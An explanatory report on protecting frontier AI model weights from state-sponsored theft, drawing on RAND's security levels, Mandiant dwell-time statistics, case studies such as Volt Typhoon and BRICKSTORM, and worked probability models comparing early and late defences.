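CISA grades an organisation's progress in four stages, called Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. At the Traditional stage, staff mostly set access rules by hand and seldom change them. At the Optimal stage, automated systems adjust access to suit the circumstances. RAND ties its security levels to these stages. SL1 requires at least Traditional, the lowest stage, SL2 requires Initial, SL3 Advanced and SL4 Optimal. SL5 has no stage of its own because Optimal is the highest, but it includes everything required at SL4.

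RAND groups zero trust with the protection of the network and other assets, near password rules and separate guest networks, rather than with weight security. Several of the experts it interviewed singled out such fundamentals as critical at SL2 and beyond.

The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, defenders must assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities". RAND says attackers may have these because they are insiders, know of software flaws that nobody has reported, or have spent more time studying the system than the people who built it. This assumption is close to assume breach but broader, because it covers skill as well as access, so defenders can't rely on having thought of everything.

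Many of the SL3 measures that follow protect the last steps to the weights. RAND wants fewer people authorised to reach them, interfaces that make them hard to copy, and two independent layers of security. But the key theme of SL3 is reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an intruder could try to exploit, including laptops and office software. The assumption is harsher at SL4, where defenders no longer trust software guarantees or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and the most important protections have to be built into the hardware.

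RAND's levels specify what an intruder may already control, which the phrase "assume breach" leaves open. At SL3 the intruder may hold an employee's account or laptop. At SL4 they may also have compromised the ordinary software on the servers. An organization that says it assumes breach could mean either, and defending against the second costs far more.

### From the assumption to the budget

Defenders assume breach because a strong attacker will sometimes get in, and they cannot tell when. The protection of the weights therefore must not depend on the network being free of intruders.

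The first premise is hard to dispute. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, the software that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic, and expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time. Spyware has reached the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security software company. The second premise is an empirical claim about how long intruders stay unnoticed, so the figures for state intrusions are directly relevant. The cases of the credit bureaus and Lockheed Martin's "almost missed" intruder are at least consistent with it.

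The argument also depends on the damage being irreversible, a premise people seldom state. A company that can restore its files from a backup may reasonably put up with an occasional undetected intruder. NSA's advice includes being ready for "rapid damage assessment, control, and recovery operations", but no such operation can recover stolen weights. The conclusion is therefore stronger for an AI developer than for most of the organisations NSA had in mind.

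The developer may not be able to meet the requirement. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Some of its experts thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone. For now, protection should depend as little as the developer can manage on the network being free of intruders.

Assuming breach does not by itself justify putting spending on the last steps of an attack first, though people often conclude that it does. The chance of losing the weights to an outsider is the chance that an intruder gets in, multiplied by the chance that they succeed once they are in. Halving either number halves the result. A developer that assumes breach cannot leave the second number near one and rely on keeping intruders out, but the assumption does not establish which number costs less to halve.

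Supporters of last-step protection need at least three more premises to justify their budget priorities. The first is that the next million dollars would reduce risk more if spent on the weight servers than on laptops. That depends on what protections the developer already has. RAND generally advises organisations to get one level of security measures working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. It also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company that has not yet enforced multifactor authentication should probably do that first.

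The second is that the burden on everyone else is bearable. The SL4 and SL5 measures that were most controversial among RAND's experts were those they expected to damage productivity, collaboration and culture. Security measures on laptops annoy people too, but isolating the weights changes how researchers work on the model itself.

The third is that the last-step controls still hold when an intruder is inside. If the staff who run the key management system log in from ordinary laptops, one compromised laptop may defeat both the early and the late defences. A developer can fix this, for instance by giving administrators separate machines, but it has to do so before it counts the late controls as a second line of defence.

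The nearest thing to official support for the last steps is an NSA design rule, "architect from the inside out", under which designers first protect the critical data and services and then secure all the paths to them. But the rule is about the order of design, and the engineer's laptop is one of those paths. Someone who wants to stop intrusions early could also fully accept the assume-breach principle and spend the money on finding the intruder sooner. Much of NSA's own definition of assume breach concerns logging and monitoring.

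A better argument for guarding the last steps of a theft is that they vary much less than the first steps, and few people need to read the weights directly. A developer therefore has rather few routes to the weights to watch, compared with thousands of ways into its network. The decision depends on cost and effectiveness, and a developer can check these claims about both against its own network.

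RAND makes an exception to its advice to finish one security level before starting the next. An organisation that has to climb several levels within a few years may need to start early on higher-level measures that would take too long to build later, while also working on the basics. Some SL4 measures fall into this group because they may require changes to how data centres are set up. A developer that expects to need them could sensibly begin now, even if spending the next dollar on laptop security would improve safety more this year.

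## What dwell times in state intrusions show

A developer has more reason to assume a breach if intruders can stay in a network unnoticed for a long time. Security companies measure this as dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection. Some state hackers have stayed for years, which is good evidence that a capable intruder can hide, but much weaker evidence about how often early defences stop one.

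### How Mandiant counts the days

Google's Mandiant has published statistics since 2010 about the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. It reports the median number of days that attackers were present before anyone detected them.

Investigators can only count dwell time from the earliest evidence of malicious activity they find, so the figure can be too low. If an intruder entered 200 days ago and the victim keeps logs for 90 days, the oldest surviving trace may be much more recent than the entry. Some intruders make this worse by wiping logs or changing the dates on files.

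Dwell time is counted until someone notices the intrusion. In 52% of the 2025 cases, the victims found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% the year before. In 34%, an outsider such as the police or a security company told them, and in the other 14% the attackers did, usually with a ransom note.

Mandiant gives its sample size in hours of work, more than 500,000, but its percentages suggest that it covers 412 investigations. That total reproduces, to the first decimal place, every share in Mandiant's breakdowns by industry and by length of stay. A multiple of 412 would also fit, but 412 is the simplest answer. That is a decent sample for an overall median but a small one for anything rare. For example, the 0.2% of intrusions that lasted five years or more would be a single case.

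### Two weeks for most, four months for spies

The median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It varies a lot with the type of intruder and with who detected the intrusion.

| Intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Dwell time in days | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 14 | Median |
| Victim detected the intruder | 9 | Median |
| Outsider told the victim | 25 | Median |
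| Attacker told the victim | 7 | Median |
| Ransomware | 9 | Median |
| Espionage | 122 | Median |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | 122 | Median |
| Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | 393 | Average |

The last figure is an average, which a few very long stays can pull far above the typical case, so it is not comparable with the others. It may also rest on few intrusions. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, or about five of 412, although the average may include cases from other years.

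Dwell times have fallen over the long run. The median was 416 days in 2011, when only 6% of victims discovered the intrusion themselves. About 19% of intrusions lasted more than a year before detection in 2018, compared with 6% in 2025. Better detection probably explains some of this decline. But ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, so a larger share of ransomware cases would lower the median even if defenders had not improved.

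The mix of cases also explains much of the recent rise. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary for executives, attributes the increase largely to espionage and to the North Korean workers, who want to keep drawing their salaries. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. So the extra three days don't mean that the average criminal has become harder to catch.

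For a developer worried about a foreign intelligence service, the relevant figure is the median dwell time of 122 days in espionage cases. In half of those cases, the intruder had about four months or more inside the network. Across all the intrusions, 38% went undetected for more than a month, which is also plenty of time for a theft.

### Flaws exploited before the patch

Two other figures from Mandiant are about speed, and both look worse for early defence than they are.

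Google's analysts track the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. They put it at 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers exploited the flaw before a patch existed, which faster patching cannot prevent.

Patching still keeps out intruders who come later. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver software before SAP issued a patch in April 2025. Google's analysts tracked six more groups exploiting it after the patch, several of them suspected Chinese espionage groups. At least two groups exploited a Microsoft SharePoint flaw before its patch, and three did after. In both cases, a victim who patched at once would have shut out more than half of the groups counted. The benefit is likely to be smaller against an OC5 operation, because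 some early groups may not have been counted and the most capable state groups are probably more common among the early ones, though state spies do use old flaws that still work.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group, which steals the data or deploys the ransomware. The median time from entry to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This applies to the 9% of incidents that involved a hand-off, and Mandiant describes it as a trend in crime, not espionage.

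Defenders may have more than 22 seconds to react, because the hand-off is often automatic. The first group's malware installs the second group's tools, and a person may start using them only later. In one case from 2025, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the hand-off, and another 45 minutes before the second group's operators became active. They then moved through the network and stole terabytes of data using ordinary file-synchronisation services. A set of model weights is about that big, so its size does not protect it if nobody limits or monitors outgoing data.

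Another of Mandiant's cases is more encouraging for early disruption. A user downloaded a doctored copy of a popular program, and a gang used the access to steal customer data and deploy ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, somebody downloaded another doctored program and a second gang got in. This time the security team removed the intruders within two hours, because it was already on high alert. However, the team missed the download and reacted only to the gang's movements inside the network. If it had caught the download, the damage might have been limited to one machine.

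### Volt Typhoon

The longest documented stays come from groups that governments or investigators link to China.

On 7 February 2024, CISA, NSA and the FBI issued a joint warning about Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had broken into the networks of critical infrastructure operators in the United States, and CISA (2024) reported signs that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It studies each target at length before breaking in, then relies on valid accounts and on tools already in the victim's systems. This technique, called "living off the land", leaves very little malware to find.

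In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the agencies' list of urgent fixes starts with patching internet-facing systems, particularly the appliances that Volt Typhoon often exploits. The list also includes phishing-resistant multifactor authentication and central log storage.

Volt Typhoon's aim partly explains its five-year stay. According to the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024), the evidence strongly suggests that China was preparing destructive attacks on infrastructure for use in a major crisis or a conflict with the United States. An intruder with that aim has to keep its access until the crisis or conflict begins.

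### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications companies to get information. Mandiant tracks the group as UNC5807, whose activity it calls generally consistent with public reports about Salt Typhoon. Mandiant thinks the group has probably been active since 2020.

Once the group controls a router or another device at the network's edge, it uses the device's built-in functions to record the traffic passing through. Some of that traffic contains unencrypted passwords, which the group uses to move further into the network until it reaches systems that carry communications of intelligence value. It records those communications too, moves the recordings to poorly monitored equipment at the network's edge, and sends them out from there. The group stayed in some victims' networks for several years.

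The group hardly needs to access employees' laptops or file servers, where most companies look for intruders. It also has a reason to stay as long as it can, because its targets produce new communications every day.

### BRICKSTORM

Mandiant associates the BRICKSTORM backdoor with UNC6201, a suspected Chinese espionage group. The group installs it on appliances that can't run security monitoring software, and probably captures valid logins there.

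The group uses those logins to reach the servers that run a company's virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that share the same hardware. It copies the virtual machines that hold logins and other secrets and reads the copies while they are switched off, so the security software inside them never starts and raises no alarm. Mandiant also found that the group had searched the mailboxes of developers, system administrators, and people whose work related to China's economic and espionage interests.

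Of the three campaigns, this one is the closest to what an AI developer should fear. Mandiant investigated more cases in high technology than in any other industry in 2025 (17% of the total), and BRICKSTORM's operators targeted the people and machines that control access to the rest of a victim's systems. If a developer kept the decryption keys for its weights in an ordinary virtual machine, an intruder with this kind of access might copy them without logging in to the key management system.

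Many companies keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and even 360 days of logs would not cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. The record of how the intruder got in has usually gone by the time anyone looks, so analysts can't reconstruct the early phases, which the kill chain's method of learning depends on. In *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the figures, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to keep logs "well beyond standard 90-day windows". He is a vice president at Mandiant, which sells security services, but the length of these intrusions supports his advice.

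All three groups entered through equipment that most companies do not monitor, then used real accounts and existing tools, so there was little known malware for security software to detect. Attackers also had new flaws to exploit when old ones were fixed. Another Chinese espionage group, UNC5221, exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same remote-access product within three months.

This is a serious but partly fixable gap in early defence. Mandiant recommends that companies send logs from routers and virtualisation servers to a central store, where an intruder can't erase them, and have people search for odd behaviour by valid accounts. No one knows how much shorter intruders' stays would be if every company did this.

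### Attempts that never become cases

The statistics leave out two kinds of intrusion, and each omission distorts a different question.

First, dwell-time figures leave out failed attempts. Suppose a state service tries to break into 100 companies in a year. At 90 of them, a filter, a patch or an alert analyst stops the attempt on the first day, and the company has no reason to hire investigators. At the other ten, the intruders get in and stay for a median of 122 days. Mandiant would report 122 days, and it would report the same figure if early defences had stopped nobody and all 100 companies had been breached with the same median stay. Dwell times therefore can't show what share of attempts got through.

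Better early defence could raise the published dwell time. If more companies evict clumsy intruders within a few days without calling in investigators, the investigators will see mostly the harder cases, which tend to last longer. This could explain some of the increase from 11 to 14 days, though Mandiant's own explanation is enough to account for it.

About 41.5% of Mandiant's cases ended within a week, including some in which the victim caught the intruder quickly. These short cases lower the median dwell time. But a company that calls in Mandiant usually has a serious problem already, so the sample still leans towards failures to stop intruders early.

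The statistics also omit intrusions that nobody has detected. Volt Typhoon's longest stays would have been missing from every year's figures until the victims learned about them. Intruders who are still hidden, or who left without anyone noticing, are missing now. The true median for espionage is therefore probably higher than 122 days, and the short life of most logs also biases the reported median downward.

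Dwell times probably understate how long a successful state intruder can hide, and we can learn almost nothing from them about how rare success is. This is enough to justify assuming breach, but it doesn't show that money spent on early defence is wasted. Testing that claim would require counting the attempts that defenders stopped, including state-run ones that looked like ordinary spam. Dwell-time statistics leave out stopped attempts, such as the three emails Lockheed Martin blocked in 2009.

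### A spy who stays and a thief who leaves

Dwell time is also an awkward measure for the theft of weights. It covers the intruder's whole stay, while a developer needs to know how long the intruder takes to reach the weights and copy them out. These two times hardly differ for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, because staying in the network was part of their goal. A thief who wants one set of files could be gone in days. They might also stay to collect the next model or the training methods, but the first weights would already be stolen.

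A long median dwell time means an intruder is less likely to be caught in time. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 122 days would imply a chance of just under 0.6% per day. An intruder who needed one week from entry to exit would then be caught in time about 4% of the time, and one who needed a month about 16% of the time. With the overall median of 14 days, those figures would be 29% and 77%.

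The assumption of a constant chance of detection is crude. A thief in a hurry makes more mistakes, and sending out two terabytes is much easier to notice than reading email, so the true chance of detecting a fast theft could be well above 4%. Counting the intruders whom nobody ever found would lower the estimate. Still, the calculation shows why a defender who relies on detection alone would struggle most with quick thefts.

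Long stays also give the defender more time to catch the intruder. An intruder who has to search for the weights, find an account that the key system trusts and wait for a quiet moment to copy the files gives the security team a new chance every day, but the team can use those days only if it has the logs and the people to look. State groups often take their time. Mandiant describes BRICKSTORM's operators as disciplined about avoiding detection, and that kind of care slows them down. Controls around the weights, including caps on outgoing data, increase the number of days the thief needs, which makes early detection more useful.

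### The public record on stolen weights

As of early October 2026, no government or AI developer seems to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The Meta and Mistral models that RAND counts as irreversibly lost were leaked. Mandiant saw intruders target AI developers in 2025 and steal login details for AI applications. Kutscher also mentions distillation attacks, but those don't copy the weight file.

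The lack of public reports of stolen weights is fairly good evidence that no extortion gang has taken them from a leading developer. Gangs tell their victims, because otherwise nobody pays. A gang that had the weights would probably have demanded a ransom or offered them for sale, and the story would have been hard to keep out of the news. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence about intelligence services, which have every reason to keep a theft secret and can run a stolen model on their own computers without showing it to anyone.

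The public learns of a state theft only if someone notices the intruder, the logs show that the weights were taken, and the victim or a government decides to disclose it. In Mandiant's experience, a company that discovers a long intrusion often can't establish what the intruder took. If each step had a 50% chance, the public would hear about one theft in eight. The 50% figure is only illustrative, and the real odds could be higher because a developer might have to disclose a theft to investors and regulators.

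The lack of publicly known thefts is evidence against states stealing weights often and carelessly. If there had been many thefts, at least one would probably have become public, even if each had only a one-in-eight chance of doing so. But this evidence doesn't rule out one or two careful operations, or show that developers' defences are working, since there would also be no known thefts if no state had seriously tried. It is weakest for recent months. If a theft of weights took as long to detect as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, one that began in autumn 2025 might only be detected now.

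## Comparing early and late defence by calculation

Dwell times can't show how many attempts early defences stop, so nobody outside a developer can work out its real risk of losing the weights. A calculation with made-up inputs is still useful because it shows which facts the choice between early and late spending depends on, and a developer can replace the inputs with its own estimates.

Suppose an intelligence service makes 50 separate attempts to break into an AI developer's network, each with a 5% chance of gaining a foothold. An intruder with a foothold then tries to steal the weights, and each try has a 20% chance of success. These numbers are invented, and so are the inputs to every variation on this example.

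The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the service gets a foothold 92% of the time. A persistent intruder will probably get past a defence that stops 19 attempts out of 20, which is a reason to assume breach. Whether the next dollar should go to early or late defence depends on what happens when the intruder fails at the last step.

### After a failed try at the weights

The failure might let the security team trace the break-in, and the service might then give up the campaign. In that case the intruder gets only one try, so the chance of theft is 0.923 × 0.2, or 18.5%.

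If instead nobody notices, the intruder can try ten times. The probability that at least one try works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which makes the overall chance of theft 82%.

Alternatively, the team removes the intruder but learns nothing that would stop the next attempt, so the service has to start again from outside. Each attempt then has to succeed at both steps, which happens 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). Over 50 attempts, the chance of theft is 39.5%.

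| What follows a failed last step | Chance of theft | With the early probability halved (5% to 2.5%) | With the late probability halved (20% to 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The campaign ends | 18.5% | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| Nobody notices, ten tries | 82% | 64% | 60% |
| The service starts afresh | 39.5% | 22% | 22% |

If a late failure ends the campaign, halving the late probability halves the risk, while halving the early probability cuts the risk by less than a quarter. Even with the early probability halved, the service makes so many attempts that it still gets a foothold 72% of the time. To halve the risk through early defence, the developer would have to cut the early probability by about three quarters, from 5% to 1.2%.

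This advantage of late defence depends on how many times the intruder tries. With five attempts, the chance of theft is 4.5%, and halving either probability lowers it to about 2.3%. With 200 attempts, halving the early probability lowers the chance of theft only from 20% to 19.9%.

If nobody notices the failures, late defence loses most of its advantage. With 30 unnoticed tries instead of ten, it does worse than early defence. Halving the late probability leaves an 88% chance of theft, compared with 72% for halving the early one.

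The figures for silent tries are probably too high, because they treat each try as independent. If the 20% is the chance that the service knows any way past the controls, then repeating the same trick nine more times doesn't help, and the chance of theft stays at 18.5%. Real intruders fall between these two cases, since they learn something from each failure.

If the service starts afresh each time, only the product of the two probabilities matters, so halving either has the same effect. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) gives a general formula for this case. If N attackers each face n independent defences, and each defence fails with probability p, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Replacing pⁿ with 0.05 × 0.2 gives the same 39.5%.

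*Morshed* (2020), a study of how defenders divide a security budget, finds the same tie in a worked example. The network has a first link, two parallel routes through the middle and a last link to the target. The chance that an attack along a route succeeds depends on the total spent on that route, so any split between the first and last links is optimal, as long as no money goes to the middle.

### What noticing is worth

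Most real controls would detect some failed attempts and miss others. Suppose the intruder can make up to ten attempts, defenders detect each failure with a fixed probability, and the campaign ends at the first detection.

| Share of failed tries that defenders notice | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 31% |
| All | 18.5% |

Noticing one failure in ten helps about as much as halving the early or the late probability, and noticing half of them helps far more. Late controls are therefore most useful when they detect attacks as well as block them. A key server that refuses a suspicious request and alerts someone is much better than one that refuses it and only records it in a log that nobody reads.

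The simple model leaves out lateral movement, the stage between the two steps, where detection also helps. Suppose the security team catches half of all intruders there, and a failed last step still ends the campaign. If getting caught also makes the service give up, the chance of theft falls from 18.5% to 9.2%, the same as halving the late probability. If the service only loses its foothold and tries again, the chance falls to 14.4%, the same as halving the early probability. A team that finds intruders sooner therefore gets much of the benefit only if it also works out how they got in.

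Early defenders have a stronger reply: the simple model assumes they never learn from failed attempts, whereas Hutchins and colleagues expect them to. Suppose each failure teaches them enough to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. Fifty attempts then have only a 40% chance of producing a foothold. If a failed last step ends the campaign, the chance of theft is 7.9%, lower than the 9.2% from halving the late probability. If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by only a twentieth, the chance of theft is 12.2%.

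If an intruder reused nothing between attempts, the risk would return to 18.5%. A developer can use its records of blocked attempts to estimate how much intruders reuse.

Lohn makes a similar point about attackers who resemble one another, since a defence that stops one will tend to stop the rest. He finds that this similarity helps defenders more than similarity among their own defences hurts them. At the extreme, 50 identical attempts count as one, which would cut the chance of theft when the service starts afresh from 39.5% to 1%. However, his formula multiplies by a similarity factor once for each additional attacker, and with these inputs a factor above about 1.01 gives a negative probability. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

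### Protection measured in time

A barrier that the intruder can beat still helps if beating it takes long enough. The security writer Winn Schwartau named this approach time-based security, and his *Time-based security explained* (1998) sets out formulas for it. The main rule is that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined, or P > D + R.

In a later article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau works through a network whose alarm goes off ten seconds after an attack begins. It takes two minutes to notify somebody, five for that person to get to a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. Detection and reaction together take 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Because nobody can measure how long a network's barriers will hold, he conservatively sets P to zero, which means the intruder can act freely for that whole time.

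He adds that notification sometimes takes as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. An intruder who needs a few hours to copy the weights could start on Friday evening and finish by midnight.

Under the rule, a developer can improve by making theft slower or the response faster. Setting P to zero is also too pessimistic for model weights, because the developer knows how big the file is and can control how fast data leaves.

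Lohn reaches a related rule for networks with many barriers. Intruders break barriers at a steady rate while defenders find and repair the broken ones. Defenders have more chances to find a broken barrier as more are broken, so the number of broken barriers levels off. On average, a defender is safe if the number of barriers is greater than the time it takes to discover and expel the intruder divided by the time it takes the intruder to break one barrier.

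If each barrier delays an intruder by ten days and discovery takes 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, the developer needs 13 barriers. If discovery and removal take five days, one is enough. Building a dozen more barriers is usually harder than detecting intruders faster. Lohn warns that his derivation assumes the defender keeps having chances to notice a broken barrier, which is true of some defences but not others. A stolen password, for instance, may leave nothing visibly broken.

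*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, describes a more detailed model that also treats time as random. The team took detection results from tests in which MITRE imitated a hacking group called APT3 and applied them to a simplified attack that runs from a company's office network to the controls of a power grid. When defenders notice something, they push the attacker back a step or all the way to the start. The model estimates how much improving detection at each step would help.

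One of their main measures is the share of time that the attacker spends "Ready", meaning that every step is complete and the attacker can strike. This measure suits a power grid, where an intruder like Volt Typhoon may wait years before doing damage, better than weight theft, which is over once the weights are copied. Developers would learn more from the model's other main output, the distribution of the time until the attack first succeeds.

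### Many ways in, few ways to the weights

The comparison so far treats halving the early probability as being as hard as halving the late one. Supporters of last-step protection think halving the late one is easier, because every route to the weights has to pass through the few systems that hold them.

Suppose the developer has enough money to halve the late probability, and each further dollar spent on a barrier cuts its failure rate by the same proportion. Spreading the money evenly over ten entrances would cut each one's failure rate by only about 7%, lowering the chance of a foothold per attempt from 5% to 4.7%. If a failed last step ends the campaign, the chance of theft would then be 18.2%, compared with 18.5% before the spending and 9.2% if all the money went to the choke point.

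Published models support concentrating money in this way. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) represents a network as an attack graph, a map of the steps that could lead an intruder to the target. In this model, the best investments lie entirely on the minimum cut, the smallest set of links that separates the intruder from the target. Defenders who misjudge probabilities move money to the parallel routes instead. *Morshed* explains that they do this because they overestimate how much a little money spent on an unprotected link reduces the risk. A security team that refuses to leave any laptop lightly guarded may be making this mistake.

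However, a minimum cut doesn't have to be near the target. In *Morshed*'s example, the only entry point is as good a place to spend as the last link. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) finds that either a perimeter defence or defence in depth can be optimal, depending on the network. It likens spending everything at the outer edge to protecting a database with a complicated web firewall when simple access rules on the database would do the job more cheaply.

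In another of its examples, the defender does best by splitting the budget equally between the first link and the last. If all the money goes to the first link, the attacker goes for the database and earns five times what the attack costs. With the even split, the attacker earns only as much as the attack costs. This is a reason not to spend everything at either end. An AI developer has a further reason not to spend everything on guarding the weights, because controls around them do nothing to protect its training techniques.

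Another weakness of the argument for spending at the choke point is that many early controls cover all the entrances at once. Multifactor authentication protects every account, and one mail filter protects every employee, so a developer without them can greatly improve its early defence for little money. The calculation with ten entrances fits a company that already has these controls and is fixing entrances one by one.

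The developer also has to create the choke point. RAND describes gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other forms of control. If the weights are in five places, each with its own safeguards, the money that would have halved the late probability buys only a fifth as much protection at each place, and the chance of theft is 16.1% instead of 9.2%.

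### Alarms that somebody will answer

Noticing failures is valuable, but a developer who puts alarms everywhere could get mostly false ones, because real intrusions are rare compared with ordinary activity.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small office with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion. Even if a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Axelsson also groups the records into 100,000 events a day. If the detector wrongly flags one event in 1,000, staff get about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real.

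He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. Two intrusions a day is also a generous assumption, because most developers probably see far fewer that matter.

In the invented campaign, 50 attempts produce two or three footholds. Suppose the campaign lasts a year, on a network with 100,000 events a day and a detector that wrongly flags one in 100,000. The team gets 365 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

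If the systems around the weights see 100 events a day, the same detector would raise a false alarm about once every three years. Even a detector with 100 times the false alarm rate would raise one only every ten days, and a team can investigate each of those properly.

The low number of events matters more here than the quality of the detector. Legitimate activity is also easier to define near the weights, because a developer can list the few programs that should read the file but not everything an engineer might reasonably do on a laptop.

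RAND takes this approach at SL4. The developer must be able to match all communication with the protected systems to a small set of well-understood behaviours, and anything unfamiliar raises an alert. Staff then either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. RAND concedes that this may not be feasible for all of an organisation's resources, which is another reason to start with the weights. It also suggests setting a trap by putting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee can use, though many experts think such traps don't work.

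The advantage shrinks if the area around the weights is busy. Researchers run new experiments all the time, and servers reload the model whenever demand rises. If this activity produces 10,000 unusual events a day instead of 100, the team again gets more than 30 false alarms a year, even with the good detector.

A team can also decide how quickly to respond to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for the response. Waiting is reasonable after an odd login to a mailbox, but near the weights every minute of waiting adds to D + R, so alarms there should be reliable enough to act on at once.

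### Layers that fail together

All these calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the failure of one defence doesn't make the failure of another more likely. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if an intruder had completely undermined all the others. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND treats the whole system's security as having failed.

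Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing against a given intruder. If the layers are independent, two will both fail 1% of the time, four will all fail 0.01% of the time, and eight will all fail one time in 100 million. Now suppose one administrator account can switch off every layer, and the intruder has a 2% chance of getting it.

| Layers | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance with a shared administrator account |
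| --- | --- | --- |
| Two (SL3) | 1% | 2.98% |
| Four (SL4) | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| Eight (SL5) | 0.000001% | 2.00% |

With the shared account, going from two layers to eight reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. Halving the chance that the intruder gets the account would reduce it more than adding those six layers. An identity system that controls logins to every layer creates the same problem, and BRICKSTORM's operators look for such systems.

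Repeated tries make the difference larger. An intruder who gets 50 separate tries at four independent layers succeeds 0.5% of the time. With the shared account, they succeed 64% of the time.

Layers can also fail together without sharing an account, for example because they run on the same operating system. Lohn models this with a dependence factor for each additional layer. A factor of three would mean that once one layer has failed, the next fails 30% of the time instead of 10%. Four layers would then all fail 0.27% of the time, 27 times as often as if they were independent. He finds that dependence most hurts defenders who rely on many weak layers instead of a few strong ones.

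No developer could verify a failure rate of one in 100 million by testing, so the eight-layer figure is only an illustration. RAND asks for more layers because stronger attackers know of more unreported software flaws. Under its definition, layers that share an administrator account don't count as separate. A developer could check whether its layers are separate by giving its testers control of the identity system and seeing which layers still hold.

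A shared account can also reverse the comparison between early and late defence. In the original campaign, a failed last step exposes the intruder. If one foothold in four comes with an account that opens the last barrier directly, the late probability rises from 20% to 40%, because the intruder succeeds automatically in a quarter of cases and gets through the barrier in a fifth of the rest. The chance of theft is then 37%. Halving the barrier's own failure rate lowers it only to 30%, because the shortcut remains, while halving the early probability lowers it to 29%. Separating the accounts returns it to 18.5%.

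## Controlling access to the weights and their keys

In the calculations, late defence did much worse when intruders could gain an account that opens the last barrier along with their foothold. A developer that expects intruders to get staff accounts therefore needs a barrier that no single account can open. Suppose again that a foreign intelligence service controls an engineer's laptop. This engineer works on the model itself, so requests from the laptop that involve the weights look normal. RAND describes measures for keeping the weights from the service, which get stricter from SL2 to SL5.

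### Few copies, on machines with no other job

The developer first has to know where the weights are. At SL2, researchers may still copy them to other company servers, provided the developer either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches the network for such copies. A search finds a forgotten copy only after somebody has made it, and an intruder may find it first.

At SL3 the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers cannot copy them elsewhere on their own. Making a new copy, for example for a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the developer monitors and records the copying.

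The machines that hold the weights or their keys do not run less secure workloads and are not shared with other companies, although cloud machines commonly are. At SL4, they also sit in a physically separate setup, which can be one server or a whole data centre. All its outside connections pass through specialised hardware that is too simple to run arbitrary programs. RAND suspected in 2024 that cloud providers' standard service could not meet these requirements, though a more tailored one might.

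### Using the weights without reading them

Anyone who can read a file can copy it, so at SL3 even authorised staff lose ordinary read access to the weights. RAND suggests three replacements, and the developer can use different ones for different jobs.

The weights can stay on a server that runs only functions the security team has reviewed and judged hard to abuse. For the public service, a function can accept text and return only the model's answer. Researchers who want to train the model further need two more functions. The first runs their inputs through the model and returns the results of its last layer, and the second takes the corrections calculated from those results and passes them back through the model.

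The review has to be thorough, because functions that look harmless can leak the weights. Someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that scores the model with any formula the caller supplies.

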